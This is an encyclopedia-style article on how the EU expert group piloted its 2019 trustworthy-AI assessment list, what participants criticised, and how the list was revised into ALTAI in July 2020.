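# The pilot of the EU expert group's trustworthy AI checklist and its revision into ALTAI

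## The 2019 assessment list and how it was tested

The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) is a voluntary questionnaire that organisations can use to examine the AI systems they build or use. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), a body of outside advisers to the European Commission, published it on 17 July 2020. An earlier version, the pilot list, appeared in April 2019 at the end of the group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In the second half of 2019, the Commission invited companies, public bodies and researchers to try out the pilot list and report its faults. The EU had no binding law specific to AI at the time, and the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

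### The expert group and its guidelines

The Commission recruited the group through an open call that closed on 9 April 2018, and the members first met that June. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the group's entry in the Commission's register of expert groups, puts the membership at 52. The group's main tasks were to propose ethics guidelines and recommend policy. It also steered the European AI Alliance, an online forum that the Commission opened to anyone interested in AI.

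In a written answer to the European Parliament, Breton (2022), then the commissioner for the internal market, said the expert group's final membership was 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. He defended the industry share by saying the group needed companies of different sizes and sectors. This balance matters for the pilot because the same group wrote the list, received the comments on it and decided what to change.

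A first draft of the guidelines came out in December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The final text, published on 8 April 2019, defines trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with the laws that apply to it), ethical (respecting ethical principles and values), and robust, both technically and in the social setting where people use it.

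The guidelines cover only the ethical and robust parts of trustworthy AI. The experts assumed that every legal duty on those who develop, deploy or use AI remained mandatory, and they chose not to explain how to meet those duties. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the official page on the trial, repeats the group's disclaimer that nothing in the guidelines or the list is legal advice and that neither creates rights or obligations towards third parties. An organisation could therefore answer every question to its own satisfaction and still break the law. In practice, legal and ethical questions were hard to separate, because EU law already dealt with privacy and discrimination, which are also among the group's ethical requirements.

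The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence derived these seven requirements from four broader principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). Its introductory page for the ALTAI web tool, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, breaks them down as follows.

| Requirement | What it covers |
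|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, people's capacity to decide for themselves, human control of the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal privacy, sound and reliable data, rules on who may see the data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
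| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, universal design |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental sustainability, social impact, society and democracy |
| Accountability | Auditability, reduction and reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress |

### The pilot list

The experts wrote questions under each requirement for an organisation to ask about its own system. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, convened a task force on AI and cybersecurity that reviewed the list in detail. Its report, *Task Force Evaluation of the HLEG Trustworthy AI Assessment List* (Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin, 2020), gives the total as 131 items.

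The questions address the organisation as "you". One, on oversight, is "Can you describe the level of human control or involvement?" Another, for systems that could damage fundamental rights, begins "Did you carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment". Such an assessment is a study, made before a system goes into use, of its likely effects on rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. A third is about "a stop button or procedure to safely abort an operation where needed". The stop button question can be answered with a yes or no, but the one on human control requires a written description, and the experts supplied no scale for grading it.

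The list was a voluntary self-assessment for those who develop AI and for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use whether or not they built it. Nobody outside the organisation checked the answers. The experts called the list non-exhaustive and expected users to adapt it to the case at hand. A question about physical harm, for example, matters much more for a system that proposes medical treatment than for one that recommends songs. Users had to judge which of the 131 items mattered and what would count as a good answer. The Commission wanted the pilot to show how the list could work inside an organisation and where it needed further tailoring.

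### Three ways to respond

The Commission announced the pilot together with the guidelines in April 2019. A statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission takes forward its work on ethical guidelines* invited "industry, research institutes and public authorities" to take part. Testing opened on 26 June, at the first assembly of the European AI Alliance in Brussels, and ended on 1 December, according to the Commission. Participants could take part through three channels.

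The online survey was the most systematic way of collecting feedback. An organisation registered, received a link by email and worked through the whole list, with room to comment on every point. By November the survey had two versions. A Commission newsletter of 26 November, which Di Maio (2019) forwarded to a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list, links to one form for organisations or individuals that develop AI and another for those that deal with it "in another capacity". The published ALTAI instead describes questionnaires for "technical and non-technical stakeholders", wording that DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* repeats. The two descriptions do not quite match. A hospital with its own data scientists that runs a diagnostic system it bought, for example, has technical staff but does not develop AI. Without the survey responses, it is impossible to tell which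 form such respondents chose.

The second channel was in-depth interviews, which the Commission called "deep dives". Organisations volunteered on the registration form, and the organisers chose among them. After the AI HLEG met on 2 October, the European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* (2019) reported plans for 50 interviews over the following month, to show the experts directly what difficulties arose in different fields. The November newsletter reports that 50 organisations were interviewed and describes them as representative of Europe's regions, economic sectors and fields of application. No official list of the fifty has turned up to check this against. Some have identified themselves. In *The EU takes on Trustworthy AI with ALTAI*, Munck (2020) wrote that 2021.AI, the company he founded, was one of the "50 selected companies", but he placed those companies in the "open workstream"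 for best practices, which was a separate channel.

That workstream was a "Best Practices" section on the European AI Alliance, where any member could post written feedback for the experts to read. The newsletter lists fifteen contributions. A few address the list directly, including a report from the Belgian coalition AI4Belgium and a post entitled "The Problem with a 'one size fits all' Assessment List". IBM presented its own software for detecting bias, Bosch wrote about its company ethos, and one post collected questions from young students. EIT Health, a European network for health innovation, reported on its survey of startups and innovators, which it had modelled one-to-one on the guidelines. The section thus collected both criticism of the list and descriptions of what companies were already doing, but only the criticism strictly tested the list.

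Even the consultation's closing date is less certain than the official pages suggest. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, evaluation list to reopen in mid-December* (2019) reports that Andrea Renda, a member of the group, told a parliamentary committee in early November that the consultation would run until 12 December and that revision would begin at the group's meeting on 16 December. The newsletter three weeks later still gave 1 December as both the survey deadline and the date by which the experts would have the feedback. Either Renda misspoke or the group gave itself extra time beyond the published deadline.

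### How many took part

Published figures for participation run from 100 to 700. Most of the spread comes from counting different things at different moments.

The earliest figure is the more than 300 organisations that had "expressed interest" between April and the launch, according to the Commission's announcement, reprinted in AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing as new policy recommendations* (2019). None could yet have filled in the survey. By the beginning of October the Commission had received over 100 completed questionnaires and made a preliminary analysis of them. This is the narrowest of the figures and the most informative, because it counts respondents who had gone through the entire list. No later total for the survey seems to exist.

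Registrations kept rising. *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a short note that the law firm Reed Smith wrote a few days before the survey closed, says that over 450 stakeholders had registered to test the list. Pupillo and colleagues give the same number in January 2020 but say that these stakeholders "have signed in and are contributing". The number doesn't support that claim, because registering did not commit anyone to contribute.

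The official count is lower. In its White Paper on AI of 19 February 2020, the European Commission stated that over 350 organisations "have tested this assessment list and sent feedback". On its later page about the finished list, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the Commission gave the same number but described them more loosely, as "stakeholders" who had "participated". These 350 may not all be among the 450 who registered for the pilot, because the survey links in the November newsletter went to every member of the Alliance, and some people may have answered without registering. If they are, and both figures count the same kind of unit, then nearly four fifths of those who registered sent feedback, which would be a respectable response rate for such a long questionnaire.

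The newsletter also gives the outlying figure, stating that the process had "engaged over 700 stakeholders" across the three channels. This figure may count an organisation once for each channel it used, or include Alliance members who joined a discussion without sending their own feedback. The Commission did not explain the figure or use it in the White Paper three months later.

Whichever total is used, probably not all participants tested the list by running a real system through it. Di Maio, who chaired a World Wide Web Consortium group on knowledge representation (the encoding of facts in a form that machines can reason with), forwarded the newsletter to propose a joint reply. She argued in her draft that ethical AI requires shared knowledge representation and invited Alliance members to join the group, but she did not mention trying any of the questions. The CEPS task force judged the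 items against its own criteria, such as whether they referred to existing law and whether small firms could apply them. Such a review of the document is useful, but a company learns different things by spending a week trying to answer 131 questions about one product. The figure of 350 does not separate these two kinds of participant, or distinguish a single startup from an association that writes for dozens.

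### A later deadline and few published results

At the launch in June 2019, the Commission promised a revised list for early 2020. The White Paper moved the date to June 2020, and the group presented ALTAI on 17 July, the month its mandate ended. None of these announcements gives a reason for the delays. The pandemic may have caused the last few weeks of delay, but it cannot explain the first postponement, because the Commission set the June date before national lockdowns began in Europe in March. The group had some room for delay because, according to the Commission, its mandate had been extended by a year after the June 2019 assembly, partly so that it could carry out the pilot. In that year it also had to produce a report on how its policy recommendations applied to particular sectors.

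The Commission published very little of what the pilot collected. A search found no survey results, interview summaries or minutes of the group's meetings during the pilot, though the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) record the group's first meeting, in June 2018. There are two brief official summaries of the pilot's findings. The White Paper has one sentence on a "key result", which concerns gaps in existing law. The web tool's introductory page sorts the feedback under four headings (feasibility, content, structure, and the relation to existing rules and best practices) and lists the improvements made in response, but does not say how many respondents raised each point.

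Readers therefore cannot tell which of the 131 items caused the most trouble, or whether developers and deployers had trouble with the same ones. The respondents' sizes, sectors and home countries are also unknown, as is how far the fifty interviews agreed with the survey. The revision is also harder to judge, because the experts' account of what participants wanted cannot be compared with what participants wrote in the survey or told the interviewers.

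Written feedback is the exception, because some participants published theirs. Allied for Startups (2019), a network of startup associations, wrote to the expert group after consulting 46 member associations, and its letter is still on the Commission's website. Such letters and reports are the best direct evidence of what participants thought, but they come from a self-selected group of organisations that had the time to write a position and a reason to want it read.

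## What companies and organisations said about the list

The published submissions, a small and self-selected part of the feedback, came mostly from trade associations, think tanks and academics. These respondents largely agreed on the list's faults but proposed remedies that were hard to combine.

### A lighter list

Allied for Startups judged the list mainly on cost, arguing that startups would use it widely only if it made trustworthy AI cheaper to build and maintain. The network asked the experts to picture a founder who is also head of compliance, operations and personnel, and who may not yet have deep expertise in any of those roles. Such a founder cannot pass the security and privacy questions to separate departments.

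The network therefore wanted the experts to drop questions about good product design in general and keep to issues specific to AI, such as biased data and explainability (whether people can learn why a system produced a given output). It also suggested arranging the questions by stage of product development, showing firms at the start which categories they needed to consider, and wording each question so that the answer would lead to a practical step.

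The network said four questions needed more explanation. One was whether the organisation had considered "the potential impact or safety risk to the environment or to animals". Comments in EIT Health's *AI and Ethics in the Health Innovation Community* (2019) show that companies read the environmental requirement differently. A British startup wrote about the plastic in its device, an Irish company about the power consumption of graphics processors, and a Portuguese company about the energy needed to train algorithms. All three are sensible readings of "environment", and a founder with an hour for the whole list cannot tell which one the experts meant.

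Cost is a fair test of whether startups will use a voluntary list, but a list that costs little to use may also be useless. The demand for practical answers partly guards against this. It is harder to meet the network's request for questions that are both as specific as possible and neutral between technologies, since, as the network pointed out, startups make products nobody has foreseen. The more precisely the experts described a risk, the more likely they were to describe a product that a given startup does not make. Sorting the questions by stage avoids this problem, because founders can skip those that do not yet apply and the experts do not have to guess what the product is.

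### Questions about explanation

Chivot wanted the experts to make a more drastic cut by removing every question on explainability and dropping transparency as a requirement. Her paper *Initial Lessons Learned From Piloting the EU’s AI Ethics Assessment List*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, quoted two submissions in support. The coalition AI4Belgium had written that "full explainability can be a challenge", and the Developers Alliance, an advocacy group for software companies, had written that it is "impossible to have complete explanations" of how AI systems produce their outputs.

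Chivot argued that nobody could expect full explanations from every system that uses deep learning, in which a program learns from data through many layers of calculation that are hard to interpret. Tools for explaining such systems were still research projects. She said that demanding explanations would also hold software to a standard that people do not meet, since nobody fully understands human decision-making either, and would discourage the use of some highly accurate algorithms. She preferred "algorithmic accountability", meaning controls that let an operator verify that a system works as intended and correct harmful results.

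The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow. Even if nobody can explain a system fully, an organisation may still be able to explain part of it, and it can answer a question about explanation with "only in part". AiDx Medical, which EIT Health presented as a case study, makes a device that screens blood samples for malaria and displays images of what it has detected, so that a medical expert can judge whether they show parasites. The images do not explain how the algorithm reached its result, but they let the expert check it, and a question about explanation would prompt a developer to think of such a feature. The comparison with people also supports asking the question, because a bank employee who turns down a loan can give the grounds for the refusal without knowing how their brain works.

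Controls for the operator also do not replace explanations for the person affected. A bank could verify that its system works as intended and still leave a rejected applicant with nothing to contest. Chivot partly conceded this, accepting that users should get a clear description of the data and "a basic explanation" of how the algorithm makes decisions. AI4Belgium's sentence, at least as Chivot quoted it, describes a difficulty but does not ask the experts to remove anything.

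Her argument is stronger as a warning about future law. She noted that the list might become the basis for legislation, and Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. Answering a voluntary question about explanation only takes an organisation some time, but a legal duty to explain every output could keep an accurate diagnostic system out of hospitals. Her main objection to transparency is less convincing. She warned that companies would lose the value of their intellectual property if they had to reveal source code, but the experts' transparency requirement consists of traceability, explainability and communication, none of which means publishing code.

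Chivot presented these criticisms as the private sector's, but companies disagreed. Allied for Startups said the list could add something on explainability. In the EIT Health survey, a Dutch startup called explainability "key", while a Belgian one thought transparency much less relevant than the outcome and remarked that people do not know how Google Maps finds the best road.

### A more exact list

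Kleczewski and Strowel, two lawyers from the CRIDES research centre at the Belgian university UCLouvain, were more concerned with the quality of the questions than with their number. Their paper, *General Remarks Concerning the Assessment List*, made six remarks and proposed remedies for each. It began with a contradiction in the list's purpose. The expert group had presented the list both as a common foundation for all AI systems and as concrete guidance for practitioners. The two lawyers considered it too vague for assessing a particular system, but also too detailed for a foundation, and said it risked repeating principles from more than 80 existing sets of AI guidelines.

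The vagueness matters most in the yes-or-no questions. The lawyers thought too many of these depended on words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", or concerned only whether a procedure existed. Kleczewski and Strowel pointed out that whoever set up a procedure must have thought it suitable, and would probably also fill in that part of the list. People seldom criticise their own work in this way. The lawyers proposed examples of good practice and internal records of how each procedure performed, including when it failed. Examples narrow down what "suitable" can mean, but the person who set up the procedure still gives the answer. The records are the better remedy because a colleague can check that answer against the recorded failures.

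Another remark was that the experts had not matched their questions to the different issues an organisation faces when it develops a system, decides whether to deploy it and puts it to use. The lawyers cared most about the decision to deploy, because it comes before the system has affected anyone. They wanted the list to help organisations and public authorities recognise when not using AI would be best for the people concerned, and to set out which checks should lead to that decision. Neither Allied for Startups nor Chivot raised this possibility. Both were concerned with how to build a product at reasonable cost, and a list that follows the product cycle may never prompt a founder to ask whether to stop.

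Kleczewski and Strowel also found it odd that the experts had put fundamental rights under human agency and oversight, even though privacy and non-discrimination had their own headings. They suggested grouping the questions on rights by the right at stake. They doubted that small firms had the mix of skills a full assessment requires. For these firms, they wanted one essential question on each point, clear enough for anyone to answer. They also wanted the experts to specify how to divide the list when one company builds a system and another uses it.

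They proposed splitting the list in two to serve both of its purposes. Managers would use a list of one or two pages when deciding whether to develop or deploy a system and when assigning the work. The people carrying out the assessment would use an explanatory leaflet with definitions, examples, the rights that AI may affect and common forms of bias. Together the two documents might well be longer than the pilot list. This would matter little in a large organisation, where each reader would need only one of them. But the companies in EIT Health's survey had six employees on average, and in a firm that small the manager and the assessor may be the same person, who would need both.

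### A trial on a real system

An early trial at Capgemini, an IT consultancy, supports much of what the lawyers said about wording. For her master's thesis, *Exploring How Developers Could Include the European Commission's Ethics Guidelines*, Stouten (2019) asked three developers to answer the experts' questions about a system they had built. She finished the thesis in April 2019 and used the draft list of December 2018, which had 65 questions under ten requirements. The trial therefore shows how developers cope with questions of this type, but not how the 131 items of the pilot list performed.

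The system was a demonstration for the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, designed to recognise six poses, such as waving or hitting someone. The developers needed 65 minutes on average to complete the list. Stouten compared their answers and separated open questions from closed ones, which a respondent can answer with a yes, a no or a name.

| Result | 29 open questions | 36 closed questions |
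|---|---|---|
| All three gave equivalent answers | 5 (17%) | 18 (50%) |
| Answers conflicted | 18 (62%) | 7 (19%) |
| At least one developer gave no complete answer | 6 (21%) | 11 (31%) |

The developers agreed far more often on closed questions than on open ones, and all three gave the same answer to 18 of the 25 closed questions they all completed. Chance explains only part of this, since three people answering yes or no at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Stouten's method may also exaggerate the conflict on open questions, because she counted "I am not responsible" and "The project manager is responsible" as contradictory, although both can be true.

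Agreement among developers does not show that their answers are accurate, because three developers can all answer yes about a procedure that does not work. The lawyers raised a similar objection to yes-or-no questions. The developers nevertheless preferred a checklist. One suggested a scale from 1 to 5 for partly complete work, and two wanted example cases to show what each question meant.

The closed format did not help when the wording was vague. One developer, asked "Is proper governance of data and process ensured?", called the word "proper" extremely subjective and guessed that the question was about data protection law. At least one developer could not fully answer the questions about whether the system was equitable in use, which definition of fairness applied and how the team measured it. These questions were relevant, because the system did have a fairness problem. It was trained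 partly on pictures of visitors, among whom men in suits outnumbered women, and it came to associate women with two of the six poses.

Some of the gaps in the answers pointed to problems within the organisations. None of the three developers could say who was responsible for the proper governance of the system, and one did not want responsibility for its compliance with ethical guidelines. If the experts reworded the list until every developer could answer it comfortably, they might remove the questions that reveal such problems.

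### A list for each field

Pupillo and colleagues, in the CEPS task force, considered whether the list's items reflected a fundamental difference between attacks on AI and traditional cyberattacks. A traditional attacker might steal a password or exploit a programming error. Someone attacking an AI system can instead tamper with the data it learns from, or craft an input that it will misread, while the software runs as written. A team that had considered only traditional attacks could therefore confidently answer yes to a general question about security. One developer, responding to an item on Stouten's list about the forms of attack to which the system was vulnerable, said he did not know them all and gave an example.

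The task force also considered whether the items suited different levels of risk, whether developers could easily measure compliance, and whether the list was likely to create obstacles for industry. These criteria are hard to satisfy together, because a question detailed enough to cover tampering with training data adds work for a small firm whose system could do little harm. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, said it contributed to the evaluation to suggest additions that would strengthen the protection of human rights. Such additions would lengthen the list, which other participants wanted to shorten.

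The health sector supplied the largest published survey among these submissions. In August and September 2019, EIT Health collected 82 responses from 21 countries. Only 22% of respondents had already heard of the guidelines. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and not everyone answered every question. Respondents rated the parts of each requirement on a scale from "not relevant" to "extremely relevant". Privacy and data governance ranked highest, along with technical robustness and safety, followed by traceability and by human agency and oversight. For example, 48 of 61 respondents rated security and reliability very or extremely relevant, and 44 gave human oversight those ratings. Fairness, accountability, and societal and environmental well-being ranked lower.

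These ratings measure the relevance of the requirements more than the usability of the questions. A respondent could call privacy extremely relevant without trying to answer any of the questions about it, and since most had not heard of the guidelines before, many of the ratings were probably first impressions. Low ratings are also hard to interpret. EIT Health suggested that respondents considered established methods of accountability adequate. If so, they may have rated accountability lower because they thought it was already settled rather than because they thought it was unimportant.

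EIT Health proposed that the Commission develop the guidelines by sector and weight each requirement by its importance in that sector. But a developer may take a low weight as a reason not to check for problems. The makers of Sensara, which uses sensors in older people's homes to learn their routines and alerts carers to anything unusual, regarded diversity, non-discrimination and fairness as not applicable. Such a system could work less well for people whose habits vary from day to day, and a developer who has set the requirement aside is unlikely to find out.

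Adding examples from each field is a safer way to adapt the list, because it helps users without removing a subject. The developers at AiDx Medical found the guidelines clear but wanted examples of existing cases. cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (2019), a policy brief by a German think tank separate from CEPS, also recommends adding concrete examples. MedTech Europe (2019), the medical technology industry's trade association, welcomed the list and sent comments on how several requirements apply to medical devices and similar products.

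### Existing law, small teams and the need for examples

Allied for Startups, Chivot and the UCLouvain lawyers Kleczewski and Strowel complained that the list overlapped with existing law. The startups wanted the experts to leave out questions of product design that other legislation already covered. Chivot gave the example of the privacy section, which overlaps with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Kleczewski and Strowel made the same complaint about privacy and technical robustness, but they wanted more than cuts. They questioned the experts' assumption that organisations already obey the law, since firms sometimes break it through misunderstanding. Where a law was hard to apply, they wanted the list to explain how to comply with it and then set out whatever the experts expected beyond it. Such guidance would help a founder who does not know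 the GDPR well, whereas deleting the privacy questions would remove a reminder. It would also require the experts to give legal guidance, which they had declined to do.

Concern for small teams was just as widespread, but it led to conflicting advice. Allied for Startups wanted only the necessary questions, while the lawyers and the Capgemini developers wanted more explanation. These requests conflict less than they seem to, because the number of questions is a poor measure of the work involved. A developer had to guess the meaning of the eight-word question about "proper governance", and a longer question with an example might take less time to answer. The disagreement over which subjects to cover is harder to settle, because better wording could not satisfy both sides. Chivot wanted explainability removed, while 13 of 58 respondents in EIT Health's survey proposed further topics, including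 the monitoring of AI products after they reach the market and the displacement of workers.

Commenters disagreed much less about examples. Chivot wanted case studies from different sectors, and Kleczewski and Strowel, cep, EIT Health and the Capgemini developers made similar requests. The most useful examples would come from organisations that had applied the list and found problems. The guidelines encouraged organisations to share their results and open questions with the public, but Kleczewski and Strowel expected competition and trade secrets to prevent full publication. A company that published doubts about its own system would be admitting that it had noticed a risk and chosen not to act on it yet.

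## What the July 2020 revision changed and what it left alone

The pilot feedback identified four areas that needed work: the list's feasibility, content, structure, and fit with existing rules and practices. On the web tool's introductory page, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence lists nine changes it made in response. It says the list is now shorter and more coherent, with questions that are easier to understand, consistent wording, a consistent hierarchy of questions, and logic jumps that let users skip what does not apply to them. It also says the list clearly distinguishes legal obligations from recommendations, uses fewer adjectives open to interpretation and more proactive language, and has no overlapping or duplicate questions.

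All nine changes concern how the experts wrote and arranged the questions. None adds or removes a subject, although content was one of the four areas. Chivot wanted explainability dropped and some EIT Health respondents proposed new topics, but they could not learn from this account what the experts thought of their requests.

### Length and wording

Whether ALTAI is shorter than the pilot list depends on what one counts. The experts did not give every question its own number, so readers have numbered them in different ways. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021), which used the list for a driver-assistance system, counts 69 main questions, including 21 on technical robustness and safety and only five on transparency. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a paper on AI tools for hospitals, puts the total at 63. Either figure is about half of the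 pilot list's 131 items, but the 131 appear to include sub-questions.

Counting main questions and sub-questions alike, and leaving out the answer options, gives a fairer comparison. By this count, the part on human agency and oversight grew from 16 questions to 19. The pilot list had five main questions and 11 sub-questions in that part, while *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self assessment*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, has 11 main questions and eight sub-questions.

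The logic jumps may still reduce the work. Many of the new main questions are about whether a risk exists, and the sub-questions are about what the organisation did to reduce it. For example, a team considers whether its system could create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate people, then answers a further question for each risk that applies. A team whose product raised none of the risks in this part could skip all eight sub-questions and answer 11 questions, five fewer than in the pilot list. The makers of a companion chatbot would probably have to answer all 19. It is sensible to give more questions to teams whose systems raise more risks, and the total number of questions doesn't show this difference.

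The experts were less successful at removing words open to interpretation. Kleczewski and Strowel had objected to "appropriate" and "suitable", and a developer in Stouten's trial had called "proper" extremely subjective. ALTAI still has a question about "a proper procedure" for results in which the system has low confidence, according to the summary in Inside Privacy (2020), a blog by the law firm Covington.

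In at least one question, the experts added a word of this kind, "adequately". In the pilot list, as *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI* reproduces it, the question was whether the organisation had considered telling users that a decision came from an algorithm. In ALTAI, it is whether users and other affected people are "adequately made aware" of this. The new question is stricter, because an organisation that had considered telling users but told nobody could truthfully have answered yes to the old one. However, the organisation still decides what counts as adequate.

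Some questions are also needlessly hard to read. The very first is whether the system is "designed to interact, guide or take decisions by human end-users". Inside Privacy's summary adds "with" after "interact", which helps a little, but still leaves unclear whether the system or the user takes the decisions.

The added examples are a more obvious improvement. A question on environmental impact now mentions energy use and carbon emissions, which makes its meaning clearer. Allied for Startups had asked for more explanation of the pilot list's environmental question. The security questions name data poisoning (tampering with training data) and model evasion (crafting inputs that a system will misclassify), the kinds of attack that concerned the CEPS task force.

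### The chatbot question in both versions

Both lists have a question on whether people know that they are dealing with a machine.

| | Pilot list | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The system is "a chat bot or other conversational system" | People could be confused about whether they are dealing with a human or an AI system |
| What the organisation must answer | Are users "made aware that they are interacting with a non-human agent"? | "Are end-users or subjects informed that they are interacting with an AI system?" |
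| Whom it covers | End users | End users and subjects, meaning people the system affects |

Whether the question applies depends on the risk of confusion in ALTAI, rather than on the type of product as in the pilot list. A company that uses AI to write personal-sounding emails to job applicants might have skipped the pilot question, since it does not run a chatbot and the applicants are not its users. With ALTAI it has to consider whether applicants will think a person wrote to them. The drawback is that a bank convinced that its customers can recognise a chatbot may decide there is no risk of confusion and skip the question about informing them, which the pilot list applied to every chatbot.

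The same matter comes up again under transparency, with chatbots and "robo-lawyers" as examples (quoted in Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023, *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence: A review and recommendations*). The experts therefore did not remove all duplicates. Borg and colleagues found more under accountability, where the questions on auditing largely repeat those on traceability and explainability, and several on risk management repeat those on safety. They recommended merging the duplicates. Some repetition may be useful when a lawyer answers one part and an engineer another, but a small team that answers everything will have to answer the same question twice.

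### The fundamental rights assessment

The experts changed both the wording and the position of the question on the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). In the pilot list, it was one item under human agency. An organisation had to say whether it had carried out an assessment "where there could be a negative impact on fundamental rights", and a neighbouring question covered trade-offs between principles and rights. In ALTAI, the FRIA is a separate step to take before the seven requirements. *Fundamental Rights*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, contains sample questions on discrimination, children, privacy, and freedom of expression and assembly.

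If a city planned to use AI to rank applications for social housing, its staff could answer yes or no to the pilot list's question about a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), but the item itself did not tell them how to begin one. With ALTAI, they would first check whether the system could discriminate on grounds such as ethnic origin, disability or age, and whether they had processes to test for and correct bias during development, deployment and use. They would then consider the interests of children in the families that apply. Under privacy, they would consider whether the city needs a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The questions on expression and assembly might take little time, unless the system draws on applicants' social media posts. The staff would turn to human oversight and the other requirements only after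 answering these questions.

None of the sample FRIA questions is about the right to an effective remedy, which would matter to a family that the system had wrongly placed at the bottom of the ranking. ALTAI has a question on redress, but it comes at the end, under accountability. The experts offered the FRIA questions only as examples and the city could add its own, but staff who are new to the subject may not notice what is missing.

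The new position and the sorting of the sample questions by right match what Kleczewski and Strowel had asked for, but their paper may not have caused the change. The 2019 guidelines already called for a FRIA before a system is developed, and *Human Agency and Oversight*, an online handbook entry that follows the guidelines closely, repeats the point. The experts may have just brought the list closer to their own guidelines.

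The two documents still differ on timing. An organisation can fill in ALTAI for a finished product, so it can do the FRIA before the list but long after the design was settled. If the city bought its ranking system from a supplier, it might discover a problem when its only practical choices were to accept the system or cancel the purchase.

The revised step is also more work for many organisations. The pilot question applied only where a system might harm rights, whereas the experts now recommend a FRIA before any self-assessment. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham point out that private companies do not commonly carry out such assessments. They had expected the web tool to include a FRIA in its scoring, but it does not. A company can therefore get the same result whether it skips the FRIA, finds a serious problem through it, or completes it and finds nothing wrong.

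### How the web tool works

Barry O'Sullivan, the expert group's vice-chair, developed the web version with his team at University College Cork. The European Commission describes it as a prototype and also offers the list as a PDF.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team of designers and developers, data scientists, procurement staff, the people who will work with the system, lawyers or compliance officers, and managers. In a small firm, one person would have to fill several of these roles. Users can consult a glossary, the relevant parts of the guidelines, and examples in boxes beside the questions. Examples were the request commenters had agreed on most. If neither these aids nor the European AI Alliance's page helps, the group advises seeking outside counsel.

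The tool has a section for each of the seven requirements, and colours show the purpose of the questions. White questions are for describing the system. Answers to blue questions contribute to the recommendations, and red text marks the places where an organisation rates its own compliance. At the end, the tool produces a list of recommendations and a spider diagram with one axis for each requirement.

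This separation may explain why a low rating does not always lead to advice. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) reports lower scores for human agency and for societal and environmental well-being, but no recommendations on either. Users would struggle to find out why because, as Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham observe, the tool does not show how much each question contributes to the score or what happens to written answers.

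Only the organisation using ALTAI can see its results. This should encourage honest answers, since a company can record a weakness without revealing it to customers or competitors. The experts do not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements, and they accept no liability for losses from relying on the tool.

### Requests the experts did not meet

The questions on explainability stayed, despite Chivot's objections. One is whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and another is about informing them of the purpose, criteria and limitations of those decisions. An organisation could answer the second with much the same basic explanation that Chivot herself thought users should get. According to the glossary, making a system auditable does not necessarily mean disclosing business models or intellectual property. That partly addresses her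 concern about trade secrets, although the 2019 guidelines had already said this.

The tool still does not always distinguish legal duties from recommendations. The glossary explains when the GDPR obliges an organisation to appoint a data protection officer, which is the kind of help Kleczewski and Strowel wanted. But none of the tool's colours marks a question as a legal duty. One security question presents official certification and compliance with "specific security standards" as alternatives, without indicating whether the law requires either.

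The experts also did not issue versions for different stages of product development, although Allied for Startups had suggested arranging the questions by stage. Borg and colleagues found that ALTAI often reads like a checklist for a finished product and recommended separate versions for the concept, development and operation of a system. They also wanted groups of ethicists and engineers to adapt the list to particular industries. In July 2020 the expert group produced a document on healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector, but it concerned the group's policy recommendations and was not a set of sector checklists.

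Organisations that share responsibility for a system got little help in dividing up the questions. Borg and colleagues noted that a supplier of driver-assistance software would need the carmaker's help to answer some of them, such as how to tell drivers when they can rely on the system. A supplier working alone might mark such a question as not applicable, and the carmaker might assume the supplier had dealt with it.

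### Self-assessment without a pass mark

Inside Privacy noted at the time that no certification scheme let companies signal that they followed ALTAI. DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industry, defended self-assessment on the day of publication. In *High-Level Expert Group unveils new tool for responsible AI* (2020), its director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, argued that businesses need such instruments "to show they are responsible actors" and to tailor technology to their own circumstances. DIGITALEUROPE was praising a tool it had helped to develop as a member of the expert group, and it described its own role in that work as "instrumental".

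The experts let a company leave out irrelevant questions or add new ones. The argument for this tailoring is persuasive, because a company knows its product better than an outsider does. But the same freedom weakens the claim that a company can use the results to show that it acts responsibly. If it publishes its chart, readers cannot tell which questions it left out or whether its answers are true.

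Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham compare self-assessment to marking one's own homework. They accept that it is cheap and easy to run, but argue that an independent assessor may see improvements the organisation would miss. They point to financial accounts, where outside audits are routine. Kleczewski and Strowel's objection to questions about whether a procedure exists still applies, because ALTAI has many such questions.

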